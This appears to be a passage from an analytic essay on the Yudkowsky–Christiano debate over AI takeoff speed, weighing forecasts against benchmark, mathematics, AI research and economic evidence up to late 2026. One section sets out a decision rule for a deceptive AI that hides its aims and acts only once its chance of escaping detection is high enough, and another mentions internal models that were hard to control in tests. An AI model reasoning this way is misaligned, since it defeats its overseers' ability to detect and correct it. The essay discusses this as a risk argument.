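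Yudkowsky had accepted a connection of this kind. When Cotra asked how his view of takeoff would change if chimpanzees and humans differed mostly in brain size, he said that would be "a pretty different world". If evolution had simply added more of the same brain tissue and intelligence had increased predictably, he said, intelligence would be less frightening. He didn't think that had happened. Elephants' brains weigh three or four times as much as ours, and large dinosaurs could have supported bigger brains more easily than our ancestors could, so if size were enough, one of them should have reached human-level intelligence first. Christiano replied that brains had been growing faster and faster in both primates and birds, and that chimpanzees were already exceptional. They didn't settle the biology, but large neural networks test a similar idea in machines, and making them larger worked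 better than Yudkowsky had expected.

Yudkowsky may also have made a more specific mistake. In a later instalment of the debate, between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Cotra described him as arguing that people wouldn't find GPT-4 more coherent than GPT-3. In his reply, he neither accepted nor corrected her paraphrase. If she understood him correctly, he was wrong about GPT-4 in the way Christiano would have predicted.

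It is hard to say how far Yudkowsky should have changed his view, because he and Christiano never agreed on what counts as a big innovation. Christiano listed changes that researchers had made or might make to the transformer, and Yudkowsky called several of them large. Christiano pointed out that by this standard large changes were arriving more than once a year. Yudkowsky answered that big changes to try are easy to find, but ones that bring big improvements are much harder to find. A defender of Yudkowsky could say the missing innovation came later, when AI companies began rewarding successful chains of reasoning. But this changed the training, not the network's design, and the resulting models were further steps in a series that people were already using.

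### Precursors and sudden effects

Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems would come first. He told Christiano that after any fast takeoff, people would be able to look back and find precursors, perhaps including GPT-3. But he denied that a system with most of the technology must have most of the effect, or even a tenth of it. For example, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts protein shapes well enough to start replacing other methods, which the original AlphaFold couldn't do. He also knew of no earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's value.

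His most worrying example was an AI that wants to hide what it is doing. If it can conceal only 95% of the meaning of its actions, it will do nothing suspicious, because it doesn't want to get caught. If it can conceal everything, it will act. The logic is easy to write down. Let p be the chance of escaping notice, G what the AI gains by succeeding and L what it loses if someone catches it. It acts when

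p × G > (1 − p) × L

If L is 19 times G, the AI waits until p passes 95%. Its behaviour therefore changes all at once, even if its skill at hiding improves only a little every month.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks GPT-3 and GPT-4 refuted a fast takeoff, because years of steady improvement can come before a sudden break that nobody would see in the trend beforehand. It is a weaker answer to the critics' complaint. They say that the gradual view gave a higher probability to what happened, and an outcome is stronger evidence for a theory that made it likely than for one that merely allowed it.

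Cotra thought Yudkowsky was looking for smooth trends in the wrong places. Christiano expects steady trends in things that many people are working hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, and not in things that hardly anyone is trying to improve, such as how high a machine can fly. The Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk made little immediate difference to travel. Cotra said that on Christiano's view, the Kitty Hawk moment for transformative AI "already happened". Yudkowsky replied that the Wright Flyer just flew one day, and that the history of transport would have been little help in predicting it. Both can be right, since an invention can come as a surprise and still take decades to matter.

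Christiano had a similar explanation for Go, which Yudkowsky regarded as a sudden jump. Before DeepMind, Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. DeepMind's figures put AlphaZero about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, or 16 years of normal progress in roughly five. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, Christiano guessed that AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of the trend, which he admitted was a lot more than the five he had first suggested. But few people had worked on computer Go before DeepMind put a large team on it. He expected jumps in neglected areas, and much steadier progress in an industry that was already spending as much as it could.

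Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in the later discussion, expected wild acceleration once AI was improving AI. He thought it would take a "separate, additional miracle" for somebody to find a hugely better algorithm at the same time, with no cruder version before it. In 2021, before GPT-4, he also drew a gradualist lesson from language models. He said that AIs were mastering a great deal of mathematics and language with the equivalent of far less than a human brain, and took this as significant evidence that their development would be smoother than ours had been.

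Ngo gave another reason to expect smoothness. He told Yudkowsky that people will fill in whatever AI can't do, so no single missing skill will hold everything back and then suddenly stop doing so. Yudkowsky said something like this was already part of his view. He expected AI to change the economy only modestly while it needs people to fill the gaps, and the break to come when it no longer needs them. On this point, their predictions are nearly the same until that break.

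### Whether the near-human period fits his theory

Yudkowsky's surprise in 2023 at the length of the near-human period is compatible with his argument about precursors, which concerns what happens after that period. He had allowed for such a period in 2021. In his comments on Christiano's essay, he wrote that people might build things other than human-level minds first and that "maybe they hang around for a few years", adding that if GPT-3 counted, those years had already begun. A week later he said there might or might not be a period of three months or two years with "strange half-genius systems running around", though nobody would let them build houses.

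By December 2026, the period had lasted six and a half years if it started with GPT-3, or three years and nine months if it started with GPT-4. Both are well over two years, and six and a half years counts as "a few" only on a generous reading. Yudkowsky didn't rule out a period this long, but he can't have thought it very likely, since he was already surprised in 2023, when it was much shorter. Each further year should move him a little more towards Christiano's view.

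His approving reply of 2010, about controlling the Earth being only modestly harder than understanding a sentence, allows even more time. One of his defenders in the 2023 thread pointed out that he was replying to a comparison with chess, in which computers took a few decades to get from making legal moves to beating grandmasters. On that reading, the remark is still on course to come true, and it is almost no evidence about whether the last part of the progress will be sudden.

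Yudkowsky had told Patel that the period might last until AI was better than people at building AI, so a long wait may only show that AI this capable is hard to build. Christiano expected AI to take over that research gradually while the world carried on. In 2021 he asked Yudkowsky about a time when AI would be doing all of it. Yudkowsky said this sounded like "something that happens after the end of the world", though he didn't want to be too definite before he understood what Christiano meant. They therefore disagree about how much of the work of building AI can be done by AI before everything changes, which is something people can observe.

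### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

The two men's one formal bet was the one on the Mathematical Olympiad. In Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he put the chance of a gold medal below 8%, against Yudkowsky's 16% or more. They measured the stakes in bits, where one bit doubles the weight a listener should give to one forecaster relative to the other:

if an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit

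if none does, Christiano gains log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Some readers weren't sure that this met the exact terms of the bet, but it was close enough to count in Yudkowsky's favor. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Christiano had also given less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which these models failed to solve.

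The result is better evidence about how soon AI would become good at mathematics than about how suddenly it would do so. One reader of the bet remarked that people tend to confuse these two questions because Christiano seemed to believe that AI would arrive late and that progress would be smooth. He could be right that progress is smooth even if he was wrong about the timing.

Later progress in mathematics looked much more sudden. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, May 2026). In November the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, was proved with AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by the LessWrong writer djbinder (December 2026), ranked open problems by how often papers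 mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. That was 16 times the earlier record rate of four in a year.

This fits well with Yudkowsky's 2021 prediction that the time AI takes to go from first being competent at a narrow task to beating the best humans would keep getting shorter, as it had from chess to Go. Only 16 months passed between the Olympiad gold medals and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Christiano had expected AI to take years rather than decades to go from the level of an average school pupil to that of an Olympiad medallist, but he seems not to have expected anything like what followed.

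Results can come in a burst without a sudden jump in ability, though. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, but METR describes a trend rather than a single leap.

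A simple formula shows how such a trend can produce a sudden effect. Suppose a model with horizon H solves a problem that would take a person L hours with probability

P = 1 ÷ (1 + L ÷ H)

For a problem of 1,000 hours, the chance of solving it is 0.1% when H is 1 hour, 1% at 10 hours, 9% at 100 hours and 50% at 1,000 hours. If H grows tenfold a year, there are almost no solutions for two years and then many. L isn't known for real mathematical problems, so the numbers are only an illustration. But Christiano had described the same pattern in 2021 when he explained how he would forecast test scores. He said that scores on hard problems stay flat for a while and rise later, so a forecaster should look at problems of many difficulties.

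The wave of proofs is therefore consistent with both views. It supports Yudkowsky's general point that smooth progress can have sudden effects, and anyone who had watched only the famous open problems would have had little warning. Christiano can answer that progress on easier problems, including the Olympiad's, did give warning.

Yudkowsky had told Ngo that a long period of AIs that converse and run companies but are poor at science would be "quite weird", and the same dates help to test this. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could hold a humanlike conversation by early 2023, and AI's first famous results in mathematics came about three years later. That fairly long gap somewhat favours Christiano's view. But the models of 2023 were not running corporations, so only part of the situation Yudkowsky described came about. He also thought mathematics needed shallower thinking than science, so he could say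 that the test isn't over.

### AI research and money

AI research is the field that matters most to this dispute. In 2021 Christiano named a specific milestone for it, an AI that makes people and machines together twice as good at further AI progress. He thought the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three months.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The estimated speed-up is close to Christiano's milestone, though it covers one company rather than the whole field, and only tasks with clear goals. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence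 METR found most informative, saying it could help others go faster.

AI was still much weaker at coming up with new research ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. So AI was speeding up research substantially before it could replace the researchers, as Christiano had predicted. Yudkowsky's theory allows this, since his condition for an explosion had not been met, but he had shown little sign of expecting it.

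Another of his expectations looks better. He told Christiano that the dangerous system would probably be a research prototype, much more advanced than anything on sale. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to control in tests. This gap makes it harder for the public to see gradual progress, even if it is happening. It doesn't show that progress was sudden, because each company could have a long series of prototypes.

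The economic evidence is mixed. Yudkowsky and Christiano had each named an economic sign that would favour the other's view. Yudkowsky said that once spending on particular general-AI projects passed $50 billion, the world would start to look a little more like the one Christiano expected. In November 2026, the Bank of England warned that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). That figure is borrowing by several companies, not spending on one project, but it suggests that AI had become the heavily funded industry Christiano described.

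Christiano said he would suspect he was in Yudkowsky's world if AI looked "really smart" but added little value. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. This supports Yudkowsky a little, since he had long expected businesses and regulators to make poor use of capable AI. Christiano's central economic forecast, that world output will double in four years before it first doubles in one, is still untested.

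Christiano's version of takeoff isn't slow at the end. If the first doubling of research speed takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, then

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

Mathematically, the speed becomes infinite after a year. Limits such as chip supply and the time experiments take would slow it at some point, but the calculation shows how little time might separate a visible speed-up from one too fast for anyone to follow. On the gradual view, people will see useful AI accelerating research before that happens, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that they now can, but the view doesn't imply that they will have long to respond.

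## Whether others saw it coming, and what that does to trust in MIRI's forecasts

Most AI researchers and professional forecasters underestimated language models too. In *Language models surprised us*, published in Planned Obsolescence in August 2023, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper compared earlier forecasts with what had happened. AI has since passed the scores they reported, but their comparison still helps in judging Yudkowsky's surprise, because missing something that nearly everyone missed is a smaller fault than missing something obvious.

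### What forecasters expected

The best evidence in the review comes from two sets of test questions. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on a wide range of academic and professional subjects, and guessing gives about 25%. MATH has problems from American high-school mathematics contests. When researchers introduced these tests, GPT-3 scored 44% on MMLU and the best model scored about 7% on MATH. The MATH paper reported in January 2021 that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, and said that if this continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms "rather than just scale". So Yudkowsky wasn't alone in doubting what larger networks could do.

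In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. The entrants were "superforecasters", people who consistently predict events better than experts and the public do. They forecast the best scores that any model would have by June 2022:

MMLU: forecast 57%, result 68%

MATH: forecast 13%, result 50%

The forecasters had considered both results extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH. When they predicted 52% by 2025, he wasn't sure his own range would have reached even 50%. GPT-4 later scored 86.4% on MMLU, close to the expert level of 89.8%.

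The MATH forecast was unlucky as well as wrong. The 50% came from a single model, Minerva, which its makers announced one day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7%, so a forecast of 13% would have been too high if the contest had ended two days earlier. One reader of the review also thought the problems were easier than people supposed. Computer science students had scored between 40% and 90%, but they had only an hour for 20 problems and had to calculate by hand.

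Surveys by the research group AI Impacts covered a wider range of abilities. In 2016 it asked machine-learning experts when AI would reach various milestones, and their forecasts were reasonably accurate overall, but too optimistic about games and robotics and too pessimistic about language and programming. For example, they expected AI to write simple sorting programs in about 2026, and it did so in 2021. Bensinger's surprise that language came so early was therefore common. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in mid-2022, the experts did worse. They thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay, or from answering easily searchable questions better than an expert. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months.

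Some forecasts did hold up. In mid-2022 Steinhardt assigned probabilities to a range of possible scores for July 2023. The actual MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, both fairly near the middle. By his account, machine-learning researchers also forecast results on these tests reasonably well in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting competition held in late 2022, while superforecasters again guessed too low. Researchers had apparently learned from the surprises of 2022, at least about test scores.

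They did less well at forecasting spending. Both groups in the tournament thought the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million, whereas Cotra expected one to pass $1 billion by 2025. According to a reader who looked up the details, the experts began with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters. If Cotra was right, listening to the superforecasters made the experts less accurate, despite the superforecasters' excellent general records.

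Nobody can rank Yudkowsky on these tests, since he seems to have published no figures for them. A calculation with invented numbers shows roughly how much a shared mistake should count. Suppose there is an even chance that a forecaster is exceptional, and that on a hard question exceptional forecasters are right half the time and ordinary ones a fifth of the time. The chance that this forecaster is exceptional then becomes

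after a miss: 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 38%

after a correct forecast: 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 71%

We should trust Yudkowsky somewhat less because of his mistake. Our trust in anyone who got the question right should rise by a larger amount, as long as they really did so in advance.

### Who had written it down

Yudkowsky gave the most credit to Dario Amodei. He credited Amodei in the conversation with Ngo, and told Christiano in 2021 that Amodei had "clearly called" GPT-3 in advance. He didn't cite a text either time.

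Two public documents by Amodei and his colleagues partly support this, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* draws on both. *AI and Compute* (2018) charted the growth in computing power used to train AI systems. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published in January 2020, four months before OpenAI announced GPT-3, fitted curves showing how a language model's prediction error falls as the model, its data and its computing power grow. GPT-3 stayed on the trend well beyond the sizes the paper had tested. This was a dated, numerical forecast, but it concerned prediction error. Neither document said that a larger model would learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

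Amodei also recalls an earlier and broader forecast in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), from a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" that he says he wrote in 2017. He argued that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients: computing power, the amount and breadth of the data, the length of training, a goal that still works at enormous scale, and methods for keeping the calculations stable. He says the document wasn't about language models in particular. He also says that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, which would put it in 2018. This small discrepancy shows why a memory of an unpublished document is weaker evidence than the document itself.

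He recalls that when he first saw language models improve with scale in 2019, he thought it was "a 50/50 thing", though much more likely than other people believed. His company's spending is better evidence of what he expected. OpenAI spent roughly $5 million training GPT-3 when most researchers thought such projects were wasteful.

GPT-3 also surprised Gwern Branwen, whom Yudkowsky named as the winner of the old debate with Hanson, but Branwen has a good record on what followed. After GPT-3's release, he wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that models 100 to 1,000 times larger were possible and likely to be useful. He wrongly thought GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an "arms race" among AI developers. Yudkowsky's remark that Branwen had been more right makes sense for GPT-4, which came almost three years after the essay.

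Paul Christiano said in late 2021 that GPT-3 was "much (much) closer" to what he had expected than to what Yudkowsky had. Yudkowsky answered that it mattered to say so beforehand, ideally where others could see. Christiano said he had moved his career from theory into practical machine learning, which he regarded as an explicit bet on the method. In the conversation that Bensinger and colleagues published, Ngo remembered Christiano being optimistic about language when he visited OpenAI in the summer of 2018, but didn't know how far OpenAI had already got with GPT-2. The obvious dated text to check is Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, but it discusses how gradually AI would change the world, not language models.

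His record after GPT-3 is easier to check. In the same exchange, he predicted that over the next ten years developers would train powerful systems mostly by having them imitate people on short tasks, then adjust them with much less feedback on longer ones. That is close to how OpenAI made ChatGPT a year later. He said this had "long been my prediction", but the written version dates from 2021, so he clearly deserves credit for anticipating ChatGPT and GPT-4, but only probably for GPT-3.

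He did worse on mathematics. In 2021, his median guess was that in five years AI would solve about 10% of the problems on the Mathematical Olympiad's shortlist, excluding geometry and one kind of algebra problem. He said he had hardly thought about it. After the gold medals of 2025, the guess looks far too low, even though he was right about how developers would train these systems.

Jacob Cannell, who often wrote on LessWrong about brains and AI, has the earliest dated text of the four, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). It compares two theories of the mind. In the first, "evolved modularity", the brain is a collection of inborn programs, each solving a particular problem such as recognising faces. In the second, which Cannell favoured, the brain is born with a general learning method, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and learns nearly everything else. In one experiment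 he cites, researchers rewired ferrets' brains so that signals from the eyes went to the region that normally handles sound. That region learned to see, though not quite as well as the usual one does.

Cannell concluded that simple designs with a general learning method were a path to general AI, "and perhaps the only viable path". Yudkowsky had mistakenly expected an intelligent machine to contain several specialised systems. That expectation may have come from the first theory, which Cannell said LessWrong's founding essays, most of them by Yudkowsky, drew on heavily. A critic told Cannell that year that progress would require networks with special structure for each job, such as one kind for vision and another for language. The same design, the transformer, has since done well at both.

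However, Cannell gave no date for fluent writing, and in his post he didn't single out text prediction as the way to achieve it. He also claimed that deep learning's early successes had proved his point, when they showed only that the method worked on particular tasks. Still, he was right about the kind of system that would succeed, years before most of the people around him.

These four records show that a person could have held better views than Yudkowsky's with the evidence of the time, though not that anyone foresaw GPT-3 in detail. Cannell reached such views by studying brains, and Amodei by measuring how networks improve. Yudkowsky told Patel that he couldn't "justly" have predicted language models from what he knew in 2012. That may be true, but by 2015 somebody on the forum he had founded was setting out the case for simple learning systems, and in 2021 Yudkowsky still doubted that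 larger networks would be enough.

### The argument from track record

Cannell later argued that MIRI's doubts about neural networks were a strong sign of faulty beliefs, and that the same beliefs support much of its case that AI is dangerous. If he is right, MIRI's forecasts of what comes after language models deserve less trust too.

The fullest version of the argument from track record came before GPT-4, in Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk and governance, asked how far people who can't judge the arguments for themselves should rely on Yudkowsky's near certainty of doom. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He thought Yudkowsky's estimate deserved no more weight than one from any other smart person who had studied the subject for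 a long time.

Garfinkel gave six examples, which he called cherry-picked. At about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and probably destroy humanity. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass people, probably around 2008 or 2010. In 2008 he told Hanson that a few programmers in a basement might write an AI that would rewrite itself and transform the world. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky's early arguments for AI risk had important gaps, that he had relied too heavily on a theorem about rational choice, and that he had not publicly taken account of this record.

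The examples vary in strength. The dates for nanotechnology and AI have passed, so those forecasts were wrong. The 2008 example is more doubtful, partly because Garfinkel describes Yudkowsky as suggesting that economic output might grow by 20 orders of magnitude in little more than a week, but quotes a milder reply in a footnote. Yudkowsky said there that the figure "doesn't sound right" except for the very end of the process, after years of slower progress. In later reflections on his post, Garfinkel said he might drop the theorem example, and that he should have either defended his conclusion about trust properly or left it out. He still thought the record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

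Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology and his own AI far too early, but he expected language models to do less than they did. Too much confidence in his own picture of how the technology works could explain both errors, whereas a bias towards thinking that everything will happen soon could explain only the first.

Yudkowsky had said on Bankless that optimists were waiting for reality to turn them into "grizzled old cynics" who understand why things are hard. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, replied in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) that the cynics in machine learning had been wrong about neural networks. Statistical theory had led them to expect that a network with far more parameters than it needed would memorise its training data and fail on anything new. They gave up this view only after such networks worked.

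Pope also gave a more specific example. Yudkowsky had once argued that a complicated plan of Christiano's wouldn't work at the first attempt, assuming that GANs, a way of training networks to generate images, hadn't either. According to their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, they had, after less than a day's work. Pope thought the difficulty of ordinary machine-learning research should be easier to judge than that of alignment research, because there are so many more examples to learn from, and that misjudging the first therefore gives people less reason to trust someone's judgment of the second.

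This argument is better than a list of old mistakes because it concerns the same skill. But it relies on only one wrong example, about GANs, and Yudkowsky's doubts about larger networks were about what they could do, not how hard it would be to get them working.

Pope also objected to Yudkowsky's rocket comparison on Bankless. Yudkowsky had said that someone building their first rocket will surely be wrong about something, but that it would be surprising if the mistake made the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel. Pope answered that Yudkowsky is the critic who says the rocket can't fly, rather than the engineer who says it will, and that when such a critic turns out to be wrong about rockets, a successful flight becomes more likely. Pope allowed that Yudkowsky might have meant the optimists' mistakes, and said he had no objection in that case.

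His reasoning holds if all we know is that one of the critic's beliefs is wrong. With GPT-4, we know the wrong belief was the one about adding layers, and giving it up doesn't make alignment look easier. But the mistake should lower our confidence in Yudkowsky's other judgements about neural networks, including his belief that training won't give them the goals their makers intend.

### Replies on his behalf

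Ngo, who had pressed Yudkowsky hard about GPT-3, defended him against Garfinkel. He thought people who had made no large mistakes about AI had mostly avoided them by never making large claims. He wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for someone who opens up a new subject. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but thought people should still take their general direction from him more than from almost anyone else.

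Garfinkel didn't dispute that Yudkowsky was an unusually original thinker, but he argued that being first with an idea doesn't make a person the best judge of how likely it is to be true. Pioneers may grow attached to their theories, and some are early only because they were confident before the evidence justified it.

The disagreement has practical consequences. Another commenter, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, gave the example of a donor deciding whether to pay for work against pandemics that could wipe out humanity. Such work saves the long-term future only if AI doesn't destroy it anyway:

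value of the work = its value without AI risk × (1 − chance that AI kills everyone)

If the chance is 99.99%, the work keeps a ten-thousandth of its value. If it is 50%, it keeps half, or 5,000 times as much. Ngo answered that people should first correct Yudkowsky's estimates for overconfidence and then give them substantial weight. In an invented example of his, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of his main claims and everyone else gives them 10%. Cutting his figure in half and giving it 30% of the weight produces

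0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

That is about twice what people would believe if they ignored him. Ngo's method seems sensible, but it gives Yudkowsky's pessimism much less weight than Yudkowsky does.

Comparing track records can also be unfair to people who make specific forecasts. Christiano complained in 2021 that he kept offering numbers while Yudkowsky mostly said that some vague event wouldn't surprise him, so Christiano was bound to look worse later. We know that Christiano guessed poorly about the Olympiad shortlist, for example, only because he was willing to write his guess down. A fair comparison should give people some credit for that.

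### Whether the endpoint defence allows for evidence

MIRI's reply is the one Yudkowsky gave Patel, that the endpoint is easier to predict than the path. Its defenders add that capable systems that don't care about people are far easier to build than ones that do, whether programmers use neural networks or symbolic AI. On this view, being wrong about neural networks doesn't affect the main forecast.

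Critics think this protects the forecast from any possible evidence. Barnett, who had argued in 2023 that GPT-4's grasp of human values should change MIRI's mind, made the charge with Erdil and Besiroglu in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025). They complain that the book Yudkowsky and Soares published that year offers "vague theoretical arguments" and parables where readers would expect evidence. The three run Mechanize, an AI company, and report that critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in whether the forecast is right. But Patel, who didn't have one, had raised the same objection in 2023.

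If MIRI's theory doesn't predict the path AI development takes, then GPT-4 was equally likely whether the theory is true or false, and it shouldn't change anyone's confidence in the theory. MIRI's leaders haven't treated it that way. Yudkowsky claimed GPT-3 as a victory, and both he and Bourgon took GPT-4 as bad news. If some events can make their forecast more pessimistic, others must be able to make it less so, and MIRI's leaders should be able to say which. Yudkowsky has named some, such as real insight into what happens inside a language model, so it is an overstatement to say that nothing could count against him.

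The defence succeeds on the narrower point that someone can be wrong about methods and right about the danger. But confidence about where AI ends up has to come from general reasoning about minds, which people can check only against what happens along the way. Yudkowsky reasoned in the same general way about specialised systems and larger networks, and was wrong about both.

Some of his premises can also be tested before the endpoint. He told Patel that he expected the training that makes models behave well to break down as they got smarter. That same month, Pope predicted that future advances would "not completely break the existing alignment techniques", and that any difficulties would be ordinary engineering problems. Neither said how capable a model would have to be, or how badly it would have to behave, before he would admit he was wrong.
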